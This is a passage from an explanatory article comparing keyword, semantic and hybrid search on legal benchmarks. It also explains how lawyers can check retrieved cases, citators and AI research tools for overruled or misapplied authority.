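Suppose the gold set has three cases and a search puts two of them at ranks 2 and 5. Its DCG@10 is 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. A perfect ranking would score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so the nDCG@10 is 0.48. If the same two cases moved up to ranks 1 and 2, nDCG@10 would rise to 0.77, but recall at 10 would stay at 67%.

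### Questions in ordinary language

*CanLegalRAGBench* is the test closest to a client's question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions from real decisions, half in the style of a layperson and half in that of a lawyer. Law students and a paralegal then searched for cases that answered them, using ordinary research tools such as Westlaw and the free Canadian database CanLII. The test has 532 questions, with an average of six correct cases each. The team tested 46 combinations of search method, embedding model and chunk size.

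The best combination used the Gemini Embedding 2 model with iterative retrieval, in which a drafted answer feeds the next search. Its nDCG@10 was 0.521 and its recall at 10 was 46%, compared with 0.163 and 19% for BM25 on whole documents. Iteration accounts for only a little of the gap, because the same embedding model had an nDCG@10 of 0.489 without it. The weakest purely semantic set-up scored 0.385, more than double the BM25 score.

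The searched collection held only 1,117 documents, so ten results are almost 1% of it. The researchers also picked the extra documents at random. For a question about a landlord, the search therefore had to separate the relevant cases from many decisions on unrelated subjects, whereas a commercial database has thousands of other landlord cases. Scores would probably be lower on a full database. Even in this small collection, no set-up found more than about 65% of the gold set in its first 25 results.

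BM25 also received each question as written. A lawyer using keyword search would have replaced "my ex keeps coming back in" with terms that courts use. The result is good evidence against typing a client's story into a keyword engine, but much weaker evidence about how well a skilled Boolean search would do.

The style of the question also affected semantic search. The best set-up with Qwen, an open embedding model, scored 0.442 on lay questions and 0.508 on expert ones. The best Gemini set-up scored 0.505 and 0.537, a smaller gap.

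*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that semantic search also consistently outperformed BM25 on Korean questions about statutes, and attributed this to the difference between users' wording and statutory language.

### Facts, passages and whole judgments as queries

The Chinese result comes from LeCaRD-v2, a collection of 55,192 documents. Each query describes a dispute, and the correct results are earlier cases with similar facts, issues or applicable statutes. Tao and colleagues compared BM25 with three embedding models on 700 queries, then ran BM25 again on queries that a language model had rewritten following the researchers' rules. The table gives recall in percent, and the average also includes recall at cut-offs of 100 and 500.

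| Method | Recall at 50 | Recall at 200 | Recall at 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 38.3 | 58.9 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| ReaKase-8B (legal) | 30.7 | 54.8 | 84.5 | 57.1 |
| bge-m3 (general) | 27.9 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 50.0 |
| SAILER (legal) | 19.2 | 41.2 | 78.9 | 46.2 |
| BM25, rewritten queries | 39.7 | 61.2 | 82.3 | 61.6 |

BM25 has the best average of the four unassisted methods, but ReaKase-8B does better in longer result lists. ReaKase-8B is well behind BM25 in the first 50 results, overtakes it by the 500th, and leads by seven points at 1,000. BM25 is therefore the better choice here for someone who will read 50 cases, and ReaKase-8B for a system that passes 1,000 candidates to a reranker.

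Because BM25 performed well, Tao and colleagues tried to improve its queries instead of replacing it. Rewriting the queries raised average recall by 2.9 points, with a larger gain in the top 1,000 results (5.0 points) than in the top 50 (1.4). Three handwritten rules had already brought average recall to 60.5, so the automated search for rules added only about one point. The researchers did not test the embedding models on the rewritten queries, which might have helped those models too.

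*CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a test on 1.84 million US federal decisions. Each query is a 300-word passage from a judgment, with one citation and the sentence containing it removed from the middle. The search has to find the cited case. BM25 had a recall at 1,000 of 48.3%, against 42.4% for the best embedding model without special training. A legal model trained on examples from the same collection reached 68.5%. Its recall at 10 was 23.2%, twice that of BM25.

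Some of BM25's success came from citations that a client's question would not contain. A passage from a judgment usually cites several cases, and when Hou and colleagues removed all the citations instead of one, BM25's recall at 1,000 fell to 43.9%.

*Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (2026) repeated the comparison with one of the same embedding models, again untrained for the task. The model found 52.3% of the cited cases in its first 1,000 results, three percentage points less than BM25. A third method, which used the text in which other judgments cite each case, found 77.3%. A later judge who cites an old case often restates its rule in current terms, much as a headnote does, which may explain the result. The study did not include a trained embedding model, so it doesn't show whether using citing text would also beat one.

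### How one Canadian data set favoured each method in turn

The Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE) is an annual contest. In its case retrieval task, teams receive a Canadian federal judgment with its citations redacted and must return the cases it cited. The organisers score the returned set with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

> F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

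The winning F1 score rose from 0.335 in 2025 to 0.422 in 2026. The 2026 winner had precision and recall of about 42% each, so it missed more than half of the cited cases.

*NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes that winning system, which began with a semantic search, whereas the 2025 winner had begun with BM25. The two embedding models tested had a recall at 200 of 83% and 85%. Those figures are much higher than CLERC's, but the official collection had only 1,848 documents, so 200 results are more than a tenth of it. Because judgments in the data rarely cite a case that was itself a query in the contest, the system also discarded all such cases, a shortcut that lawyers don't have. Its best run still used keywords, feeding BM25 scores into the reranker alongside embedding similarity.

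Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) give a more informative comparison in *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1*. Their team came 15th of 22 and then investigated why, running both keyword and semantic search on the 9,556 training judgments. Their BM25 keyword search had a recall at 200 of 57.8%, compared with 4.3% for their first semantic search.

Because of a programming error, the team's software had left out a marker that the embedding model requires at the end of each text. Fixing this brought recall at 200 to 43.5%, still well behind BM25. The model was reading only the first 512 tokens of each judgment, and Canadian federal judgments tend to open with boilerplate. With a window of 4,096 tokens, semantic search reached 61.1%, ahead of BM25.

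Cho and colleagues then adjusted the two constants in the BM25 formula, which raised keyword search to 63.0% and put it back in the lead. It is unclear why this helped. They think the change reduced the penalty on long judgments, but the best setting of b, the constant that controls that penalty, was 1, which applies it in full. Merging the original keyword list with the long-window semantic list did best, at 64.9%.

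A paper could have reported that either method was better, depending on which of these steps it stopped after. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in other tests, especially when one method was tuned more than the other or the embedding model processed only part of each judgment.

### Two benchmarks that leave out keyword search

Premasiri and Ranasinghe tested paragraph-level search on British judgments. They took 4,403 citing paragraphs from 64,284 judgments as test queries, and the search had to find the cited paragraph among 8,739 candidates.

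Without further training, the best two models ranked the cited paragraph first for 40% of single-paragraph queries and in the first 50 results for about 80%. After training on similar pairs, the best model, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, ranked it first for 54%, up from 29%. Even BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 42% with this training, slightly better than any model without it.

Training also made some models much worse. One small Qwen model fell from 36% to 3%, and another model fell from 36% to 11%. Premasiri and Ranasinghe used the same training settings throughout, and those settings may not have suited these two models. Adding the neighbouring paragraphs to each query and candidate lowered first-place accuracy for every untrained model but helped several trained ones, including a larger Qwen model that rose from 31% to 49%.

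The study has no BM25 result, so it shows how far embedding models can improve on this task but not whether they beat keyword search. That comparison would be useful because a paragraph that cites another often repeats its wording, and BM25 should do well when the wording matches.

*The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) also compares embedding models only with each other. Four of its ten data sets concern court decisions, and the rest cover contracts, legislation and official guidance. Kanon 2 Embedder came first of 21 models with an average nDCG@10 of 86.0 out of 100, and Voyage 3 Large came second with 85.7. Butler and colleagues conclude that models adapted to law tend to score higher. They work for Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 Embedder.

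On the Canadian questions, by contrast, the best set-up with Kanon 2 scored slightly lower than the best set-ups with general models, with an nDCG@10 of 0.449 against 0.473 to 0.521. The Canadian result deserves more weight for everyday research, because the team had no product in the comparison and its questions are closer to that kind of work. Neither finding shows whether legal training helps in general. In the British test, one of the two best untrained models was a legal model and the other was a general one.

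Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable between papers. Saka ranks the paper's own model, GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny, above Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B, with scores of 75.1 and 69.9. Butler and colleagues had given the same Qwen model 77.1, which would reverse the order. A buyer would do better to ask for a trial on the firm's own queries than to rely on a vendor's table.

### Good cases that the gold set leaves out

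COLIEE, CLERC and the British benchmark all treat a judge's citations as the correct answers. This produces thousands of test queries without paying anyone to read cases. But a judge who needs authority for a settled rule cites only one or two cases. A search that returns another case stating the same rule gets no credit for it, and scores lower if that case ranks above the cited ones.

In *BriefMe* (2025), a test built on American legal briefs, a researcher with legal training reviewed 80 searches in which neither BM25 nor a semantic model had found the cited case. In more than three quarters of them, both had found at least one case on a similar topic. That is a loose standard, and many of those cases may have been useless in court, but scoring them all zero is clearly too harsh.

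A gold set built from citations can also include irrelevant cases. Butler and colleagues inspected an older Indian data set that paired the facts of Supreme Court cases with the precedents lawyers had cited in them, and found that many of the pairs were unrelated.

Experts who choose the correct cases by hand avoid some of this, but they can't read everything either. The Canadian team therefore had its annotators go back over 30 of the questions and judge the documents that the four best set-ups had retrieved. The team added the relevant ones to the gold set. nDCG@10 then rose substantially, while recall at 10 fell for most systems.

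An invented example shows how recall can fall while nDCG rises. Suppose the gold set has six cases, and a system puts three of them at ranks 2, 4 and 7. Its recall at 10 is 50% and its nDCG@10 is 0.42. The experts then decide that the cases at ranks 1 and 3 were also relevant, and that other systems found four more relevant cases that this one missed. The system has now found five of the twelve cases in the gold set, so its recall falls to 42%. But its top four results all count as relevant, so its nDCG@10 rises to 0.64.

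Recall fell because the original gold set was missing relevant cases, not because the search got worse. The order of the four systems barely changed, with one pair swapping places on each measure, so an incomplete gold set may still be good enough for comparing similar systems.

It is less reliable for comparing different kinds of system, because the experts re-judged only results from systems built on semantic search, so BM25 could not gain from the correction. Tests based on citations are probably biased in BM25's favor. Judges often borrow words from the cases they cite, which helps BM25 find those cases. These tests also count an uncited case that makes the same point in other words as an error, even though finding such cases is the main reason to use semantic search.

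Even with a fuller gold set, every case in it would count equally. The Canadian researchers acknowledge that they largely ignored dates and the standing of courts. In the Sacramento dispute, a system that found five helpful trial-court decisions but missed *Green* would score better than one that found only *Green*.

### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Query | Collection searched | Correct results | Outcome |
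|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CanLegalRAGBench* | Short question, lay or expert | 1,117 Canadian documents | Cases chosen by annotators | Semantic far ahead |
| LeCaRD-v2 (Tao and colleagues) | Description of a dispute | 55,192 Chinese documents | Cases with similar facts, issues or statutes | BM25 ahead until about 500 results |
| COLIEE data (Cho and colleagues) | Whole judgment | 9,556 Canadian judgments | Cases the judge cited | Depends on settings |
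| CLERC (Hou and colleagues) | 300-word passage | 1.84 million US decisions | The case cited there | BM25 beats untrained models, loses to trained ones |
| British paragraphs (Premasiri and Ranasinghe) | Citing paragraph | 8,739 paragraphs | The cited paragraph | No BM25 result |

The best single explanation for which method finds more of the right cases is how much wording the query shares with them. Judges writing about the same rule use the same phrases and quote each other. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) examined sample pairs of queries and the documents they cited. Where BM25 and an embedding model had both succeeded, the whole query quoted or closely paraphrased the document. Where only BM25 had succeeded, the overlap was weaker but still visible. The sample was just three pairs of each kind, so it illustrates the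 explanation but doesn't prove it. A tenant who writes about mould and a boiler shares almost no phrases with the judgments she needs, so BM25 has little to match.

Length matters partly for the same reason. A long query gives BM25 more words to match, but also more irrelevant ones. In CLERC, BM25's recall peaked at queries of about 300 words and fell for longer ones. Embedding models have a different problem with length, as Cho and colleagues found with their 512-token window.

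Language only partly explains which method works better. BM25 did well on Chinese cases, but semantic search won easily on the Korean questions. Semantic search also won in *Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives* (2026), which used case narratives from Saudi courts to search for articles of legislation. Those narratives come from legal documents, so BM25 doesn't always win when queries come from legal sources. A statute states a general rule, while a narrative describes what happened to particular people, and the two share little wording.

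Training the embedding model matters as much as choosing between semantic and keyword search. In CLERC, the gap between trained and untrained embedding models was more than 20 points, far wider than the gap between BM25 and the untrained models. Some semantic search systems therefore score above BM25 and others below it, so a buyer needs to know whether a product's embedding model was trained.

Collection size may also matter. BM25 beat untrained models most clearly on the two largest collections, but the queries for those collections were also written in legal or official language, so the tests can't separate the effect of size from the effect of wording. None of the tests used lay questions on a collection of a million judgments, which is the situation a lawyer or tenant faces.

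### When merging the two lists helps

Hybrid search has an equally mixed record. Its results are easier to understand when the separate scores stand beside the merged one.

| Test | Measure | Keyword | Semantic | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian questions, Qwen model | nDCG@10 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| COLIEE data, 512-token window | Recall at 200 | 57.8% | 43.5% | 58.9% |
| COLIEE data, 4,096-token window | Recall at 200 | 57.8% | 61.1% | 64.9% |
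| CLERC, 2026 repeat | Recall at 1,000 | 55.3% | 52.3% | 59.7% |

Merging helped most when the two lists were about equally good, and it hurt when the keyword list was much weaker. Reciprocal rank fusion gives both lists the same weight, so a poor list can push good cases down. In the Saudi study, merging also hurt results across all the legislation. The best merged search had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result) of 0.740, compared with 0.849 for the best embedding model alone. Merging with BM25 did improve this measure on the law of evidence, where every method struggled.

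The Canadian team tested hybrid search with only one embedding model, so the poor result isn't enough to judge the method. The disadvantage also disappeared with reranking. With Qwen and small chunks, reranked hybrid search and reranked semantic search both scored 0.426, so adding keyword results neither helped nor hurt.

Results also vary a lot between queries, which averages don't show. In *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (2026), which used Indian cases, fusion improved the ranking for 85 queries, worsened it for 36 and made no difference for 116.

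### Which search to run for which query

For a client's story or a lay question, the evidence favours semantic search by a wide margin. The Sacramento lawyer could paste in the tenant's account, note the terms courts use in the first results, and search again with those terms. This is iterative retrieval done by hand, and it lets the lawyer reject a misleading term before it affects the second search.

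Keyword search is the better place to start once the lawyer has a term such as "constructive eviction", a quotation, a section number or a party's name. It is also safer when the product's embedding model has had no legal training and the query is in a judge's language, such as a passage from an opinion.

A paragraph from a draft brief mixes legal phrases with the facts of one client, so it falls in between and is worth running through both searches. If both lists look sensible, the merged list will probably be better than either. If one is full of irrelevant cases, merging will spread them through the other, so the lawyer should read only the better list. If the database lets users search the text around citations, this may find an old case through a later judge's description of it.

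Firms that build their own system can also train the embedding model on pairs of queries and cases from their own field. The CLERC and British results suggest that this can help more than switching models. Firms should hold back some queries from training and compare recall on them before and after, since careless training can make the model far worse.

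## Checking that a retrieved case governs the question

Even the best search will rank some cases highly that only look relevant. It measures how similar the query is to a chunk of text, but whether a case governs the question also depends on facts that may appear in neither, such as which court will hear the matter and whether a later court has rejected the rule.

Many of the clearest examples come from Magesh and colleagues, who tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters between March and May 2024. As LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes, the study did not cover the vendors' later products, Protégé and CoCounsel. The examples are therefore a good guide to the kinds of mistake to look for, but weak evidence of how often current products make them.

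### Cases about something else

Legal terms that sound alike can belong to unrelated doctrines. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude". The moral wrong doctrine concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about a fact while doing something morally wrong. Moral turpitude means especially base conduct, and it matters in immigration law, for example. When the question is what a term means, a source that never uses the term probably does not answer it.

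Names can mislead a search in the same way. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned an order in a case brought by William Luther. The order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words, which probably brought its embedding close to the query's.

A search can also match the wrong issue. In one test, the question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss (a request to end a case early because the claim fails in law) in a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Results from unrelated fields that share only a procedural step are a sign of this error. Magesh and colleagues think it happened because the tool didn't identify the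 legal issue before searching. A lawyer can do that by writing the issue in one sentence and using it as the query.

Sometimes a retrieved case covers the right topic under the wrong statute. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the tax court. Comparing the section number in the question with the one in the opinion is enough to catch this error.

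Reversed roles are harder to notice. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, one query came from someone whose ex kept entering the house uninvited, even after the police got involved. Two set-ups retrieved a passage about police officers who entered a murder suspect's home without permission in 1991. Both the query and the passage involve police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but in the passage the police are the intruders. A third set-up retrieved a case about someone who had abused and threatened a partner for years. The relationship was right, but the case didn't discuss unlawful entry. Much of the same vocabulary would also appear in a landlord's claim against a tenant for wrecking a boiler and a tenant's claim against a landlord for not fixing one. To catch such errors, the lawyer has to compare who did what to whom.

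### Cases on the right topic that do not control

In the 2024 tests, inapplicable authority contributed to 23% to 38% of the wrong or misgrounded answers, depending on the tool. A case from the wrong jurisdiction is the easiest to spot, usually from the court's name at the top of the opinion. The error is less obvious when the tool presents a settled question as open. One answer from Lexis+ AI was that the Eleventh Circuit had not decided which test of causation applies when workers say their employer punished them for taking medical leave. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* on one side and other rulings on the other. *Lapham* was the controlling decision, and the rulings against it were older and came from lower courts. Checking the court and date of each ruling would have shown that there was no real split.

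The court's name is not always enough to confirm that a holding still applies. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research correctly stated what a panel of Ninth Circuit judges had held about interest on clients' money, but attributed it to the larger group of judges who later reheard the case (sitting "en banc"). The larger group had overruled the panel on that point. Both decisions had the same case name and court, so a reader could have found the error only by reading the later opinion.

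Overruled law can also reach an answer through a case that is still valid. In a trial run before the main study, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* had not been overruled, and it appeared in the tool's list of sources with a positive Shepard's symbol. But the answer relied on *Reynolds*'s description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. A lawyer who checked only *Reynolds* in a citator would have found nothing wrong. When a passage attributes its rule to another case, as this one did, that case needs its own check.

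A tool can also cite an overruling case as support for the rule that case rejected. Lexis+ AI described the rule on vehicle searches from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.* A court usually explains a rule before rejecting it, so a chunk from the explanation can look like an endorsement.

Procedural posture, the stage a case had reached when the court ruled, also affects what the ruling means. At an early stage, a court often assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would make a valid claim. A decision for a tenant at that point lets her case continue but does not settle whether the boiler was ever broken. The stage also determines which legal test the court applies. Lexis+ AI cited a Nevada trial court for the rule on when an appeal court may change an award of attorney's fees,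 but that court had only set out the test for making an award. Judges normally explain near the start of an opinion what they have been asked to decide, so this check is quick.

Much of an opinion describes things the judge may not accept, such as a party's argument, the ruling under appeal or a statute under challenge. A chunk can include the description and omit the sentence that rejects it. Westlaw's tool reported that the Tenth Circuit had recognised a federal criminal statute as unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as though it were in force, based on *Byrd v. State*, the decision in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down.

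Lawyers make the same mistake in briefs. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a brief that claimed the Eleventh Circuit had squarely held that "100% healed" policies violate disability law. The legal software company Filevine ran the brief through its new checking tool, which found the phrase only where the opinion describes the plaintiff asking to return to full duty. Words such as "contends" or "the court below" are the usual warning, but they may appear a page before the retrieved passage.

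### What a single embedding cannot represent

An encoder turns a text of any length into a fixed number of values, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, so some detail is lost. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that, for embeddings of any given size, a large enough collection contains groups of documents that no query can return together as its top results.

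For example, suppose each embedding has only two values and a length of 1, so that every case is a point on a circle. Four cases, A, B, C and D, lie around it in that order. Wherever the query falls on the circle, the two cases closest to it are neighbours, so a search that returns two cases can never return A and C. If A and C are the only two cases about tenants who complained by text message, no query will return exactly those two. With three values per embedding, the four cases can be arranged so that a search can return any pair.

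The general result is:

> C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

C(n, k) is the number of groups of k documents in a collection of n, and d is the number of values in each embedding. Every document in the group must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The proof relies on each group needing its own query. The queries for any two groups must rank some pair of documents in opposite orders, each by at least 2γ, so the queries can't be close together. The right-hand side is an upper limit on how many queries that far apart can fit into d dimensions.

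An embedding needs at least 425 values to be able to return any group of 100 documents from a million with a gap of 0.2 between scores. For any group of 1,000, it needs at least 3,296. CourtListener's embeddings have 768 values, which meets the first minimum but not the second. The real requirement is higher. For pairs drawn from 100 documents, the formula gives a minimum of 4, but when Weller and colleagues let a computer adjust the embeddings freely, with no language involved, the embeddings needed more than 18 values.

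This limit matters less for legal research than it may seem to, because most of the possible groups of cases are meaningless and no lawyer will ever want them. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which kinds of query will fail, and that the theorem doesn't cover searches where a few wrong results are acceptable. In the circle example, asking for three cases instead of two returns A and C along with one irrelevant case. The limit is more likely to matter for queries that combine several conditions, such as one for cases where a tenant moved out, complained only by text and still won. A longer list of results is a sensible precaution for these queries.

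Embedding models also perform well below their theoretical limit. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and two descriptions are correct. The embedding models struggled to find 20% of the correct descriptions in their first 100 results, whereas BM25 found nearly all of them. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its first two results. In principle, 12 dimensions are enough for that version, so the limit on dimensions can't explain the failure. BM25 depended on exact wording, and its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms.

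Negation is a more common problem for lawyers, because "the tenant may withhold rent" and "the tenant may not withhold rent" differ by one word. *NevIR* (2023) tests models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query that fits each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random ordering scores 25%. A model that ignores the negation tends to rank the same document first both times and score zero. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models.

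| Model | How it compares texts | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | One embedding per text | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | One embedding per text | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B | Reranker | 50.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Reranker | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Language model used as reranker | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning model used as reranker | 77.3% |

The other embedding models all scored below 20%, and the human score was 100%. The texts were general rather than legal, so the percentages may not apply to judgments. Ignoring negation can help a lawyer, because a search for cases allowing tenants to withhold rent will also find the adverse cases she needs, those forbidding it. But she may wrongly assume that a high-ranking case supports her.

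### How far rerankers and reasoning models help

Models that process the query and the text together do much better on these tests. Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 descriptions and 1,000 queries from the small version of LIMIT at once, and it answered every query correctly. A model that can read the candidates therefore avoids many of the limits of single embeddings, provided the first search has found those candidates.

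Reranking has helped less consistently on legal questions. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, it always helped the Kanon 2 embedding model, which came from the same company as the reranker, but it helped Qwen and Gemma mostly with larger chunks. The passage about police entering a suspect's home came from set-ups using Qwen and Kanon 2. The best set-ups with both models included the reranker, so it may well have scored that passage against the query and still left it in the results.

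Training a model on examples of negation helps it with similar examples, but often not with other kinds of negation. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained four types of model on the *NevIR* pairs. All four improved on that task, but only the conventional reranker also improved on a second test, in which the queries excluded something ("What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"). A firm that trains a model on pairs of opposite holdings should therefore test it on other kinds of negation too.

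Recognising that one case overrules another is a harder reading task. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the full text of the later opinion, in which a majority had explicitly overruled an earlier case, and asked it to name the overruled case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. Some wrong answers named a case that the opinion only mentioned. Others named only one of two overruled cases, which is dangerous for anyone relying on the other.

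GPT-5 was correct on 82% of opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. When the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, GPT-5 wrongly answered no for 55 of the 236 pairs. Gemini answered "unknown" for 131 pairs, though it had presumably named the overruled case in many of them when asked the open question. Its low score on the yes-or-no question, 42%, probably reflects caution as well as misreading. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are likely to do better.

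Free Law Project (2025) tested language models for a similar purpose, building an open citator. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had both recall above 90% and an F1 score above 80%. At exactly those figures, its precision would be 72%, so more than a quarter of its warnings would be false alarms. That could be acceptable if a human editor then reviews the flagged cases, but less so if lawyers rely on the warnings without checking them.

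Even a model that interprets *Reynolds* perfectly can't determine from that text alone that *Casey* is no longer law. It also needs *Dobbs* or a citator's record. An agent can look these up, so it is more promising than a reranker for this problem, but its results then depend on the citator's quality.

### What citators miss

Hellyer's 2018 study measured how often the three main American citators disagree and checked their labels against the opinions. According to Legal Tech Monitor, Shepard's failed to report the treatment correctly in 33% of the sample, KeyCite in 38% and BCite in 72%. These figures include missed treatments, wrong labels and inaccurate descriptions. Every pair of citing and cited cases in the sample had a negative label from at least one citator, so the rates don't show how likely an ordinary unflagged case is to be bad law. The sample also left out negative treatments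 that all three missed.

A review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the treatments the citators missed entirely were in unpublished opinions, omissions that matter less to most lawyers. The larger problem was misunderstanding what the later court had done. The sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court had overruled. Each citator labelled at least one of them as something other than overruled, and one did so for three. Hellyer also found that such a mistake can lead to errors in the entries for other cases.

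The error rates may have changed since 2018, but the citators probably still disagree. In 2026 John Rizner, a product manager at Filevine, looked up negative treatment of *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel* in reported opinions. Westlaw listed 28 cases and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%. If that means 12 shared cases out of 29 in total, Westlaw listed all but one of the Lexis cases and 16 others. This is weak evidence about which service is better overall, because it covers a single case and Rizner's company sells a competing citator. It is still a reason to check an important case in two citators if the firm has access to both.

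Even an accurate flag may not answer the lawyer's question, because it applies to the whole case. A red flag in KeyCite means the case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point she needs. Vanderbilt University advises reading the cases behind the negative treatment, because only those cases show how far the original can still be used.

A case can also rest on overruled law without carrying a flag, as *Reynolds* did. LexisNexis (2025) describes an orange "At Risk" signal for this situation. It marks a case that cited a second case, with approval or neutrally, for a point of law that a third case later overruled. LexisNexis does not report how many such cases the signal catches.

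A citator built only on citations can't find conflicts between cases that never cite each other. A 2005 decision might contradict one from 1985 without mentioning it. Filevine's citator, which the company began promoting in 2026, is meant to find these conflicts. The lawyer highlights a passage, and the system follows citations and runs a semantic search for opinions with similar reasoning. A language model then describes any conflicts.

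Rizner confirmed that a lawyer who checks only the passage containing one holding in a long opinion might not learn that a higher court had reversed the case on another holding. Filevine's chief executive suggested that highlighting the whole opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but said the company had not tested this. The collection also has no statutes or regulations yet, so a lawyer would need another source to check whether legislation had replaced the rule.

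### Rules that appear without their cases

Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research several times gave a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case, which would make checking harder. In their labelled sample, they found no citations to cases with a red KeyCite flag, though some answers discussed such cases.

Their main example concerns the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, decide related legal claims as well. The tool stated the rule correctly with a citation, then added an uncited exception for cases where the facts supporting the equitable claim are not proved. The exception's wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, from a 2003 Missouri appeals court opinion. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that opinion on this issue in 2004.

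The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag. The pattern fits this explanation, but they couldn't see inside the system to confirm it. The tool may instead have failed to attach some citations regardless of the case's status. Comparing how often it left out citations to flagged and unflagged cases would help to distinguish the two explanations.

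If the suspicion is right, the design keeps the bad law while removing the warning about it. It would also hide cases that are flagged on another point but are still good law on the lawyer's. Showing the citation with its flag would be safer. A lawyer who finds an uncited rule in an answer can search for its wording in quotation marks, first in the retrieved results and then in the full database, and run any cases she finds through a citator. If she finds none, she should leave the rule out.

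### An order for the checks

Careful checking takes time. The experts who judged retrieved documents for *CanLegalRAGBench* needed more than an hour per query on average, longer than the researchers had expected. It makes sense to do the quick checks first, so that the lawyer reads closely only the cases that survive them. For the Sacramento tenant, the order could be:

1. **Court and date.** Find out which court decided the case, whether its decisions bind the court in Sacramento, and whether the opinion is published. An out-of-state case like *Lemle* can stay on the list, marked as persuasive.
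2. **Citator.** Look for a reversal or overruling that would make further reading pointless. If there is a flag, find out which point of law it concerns before discarding the case.
3. **The passage in context.** Open the full opinion and read the pages around the retrieved chunk. Check who is speaking, what stage the case had reached and whether the judge goes on to reject the statement. If the passage takes its rule from another case, put that case through the first two checks as well.
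4. **Holding or not.** Ask whether the court needed the statement to decide the case. A remark about text messages in a case where the tenant had sent a formal letter is not a holding about text messages. A statement in a dissent is never the court's holding.
5. **Material facts.** List the facts that the court relied on and compare them with the client's. In *Green* the landlord was trying to evict a tenant who had stopped paying rent, whereas this tenant has already left. Her lawyer needs to explain why the warranty should still help her, or find a case in which the tenant had moved out.
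6. **Later treatment.** Return to the citator and read the later cases that discuss this particular point, including those with no negative label. Then check whether a statute has changed the rule.

The lawyer checks the citator twice because she can't judge most later treatment until she knows which holding she wants to use. A later case that limits the warranty to tenants still living in the property would matter a great deal here, even if the citator labelled it only "distinguished".

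## Errors in answers written from retrieved cases

The language model can still misdescribe a case that passes all of these checks, because it writes its own account of what the court decided. A lawyer therefore has to verify both that each statement is true and that the cited case supports it.

### True statements and supported statements

Magesh and colleagues scored answers on correctness and groundedness. An answer is correct if it is accurate and relevant to the question, and incorrect if any part of it is false. A correct answer is grounded if its key statements cite sources that support them and apply to the question. They illustrate these definitions with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

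| Answer | Source cited | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct and grounded |
| Yes | None | Correct but ungrounded |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded |
| No | Any | Incorrect |

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They counted ungrounded answers, like refusals, as incomplete because an answer without citations contains no false claim about a source.

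Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the retrieved text, even if that text comes from an overruled case. Most newer tests use this looser definition, so their error rates are not comparable with Stanford's.

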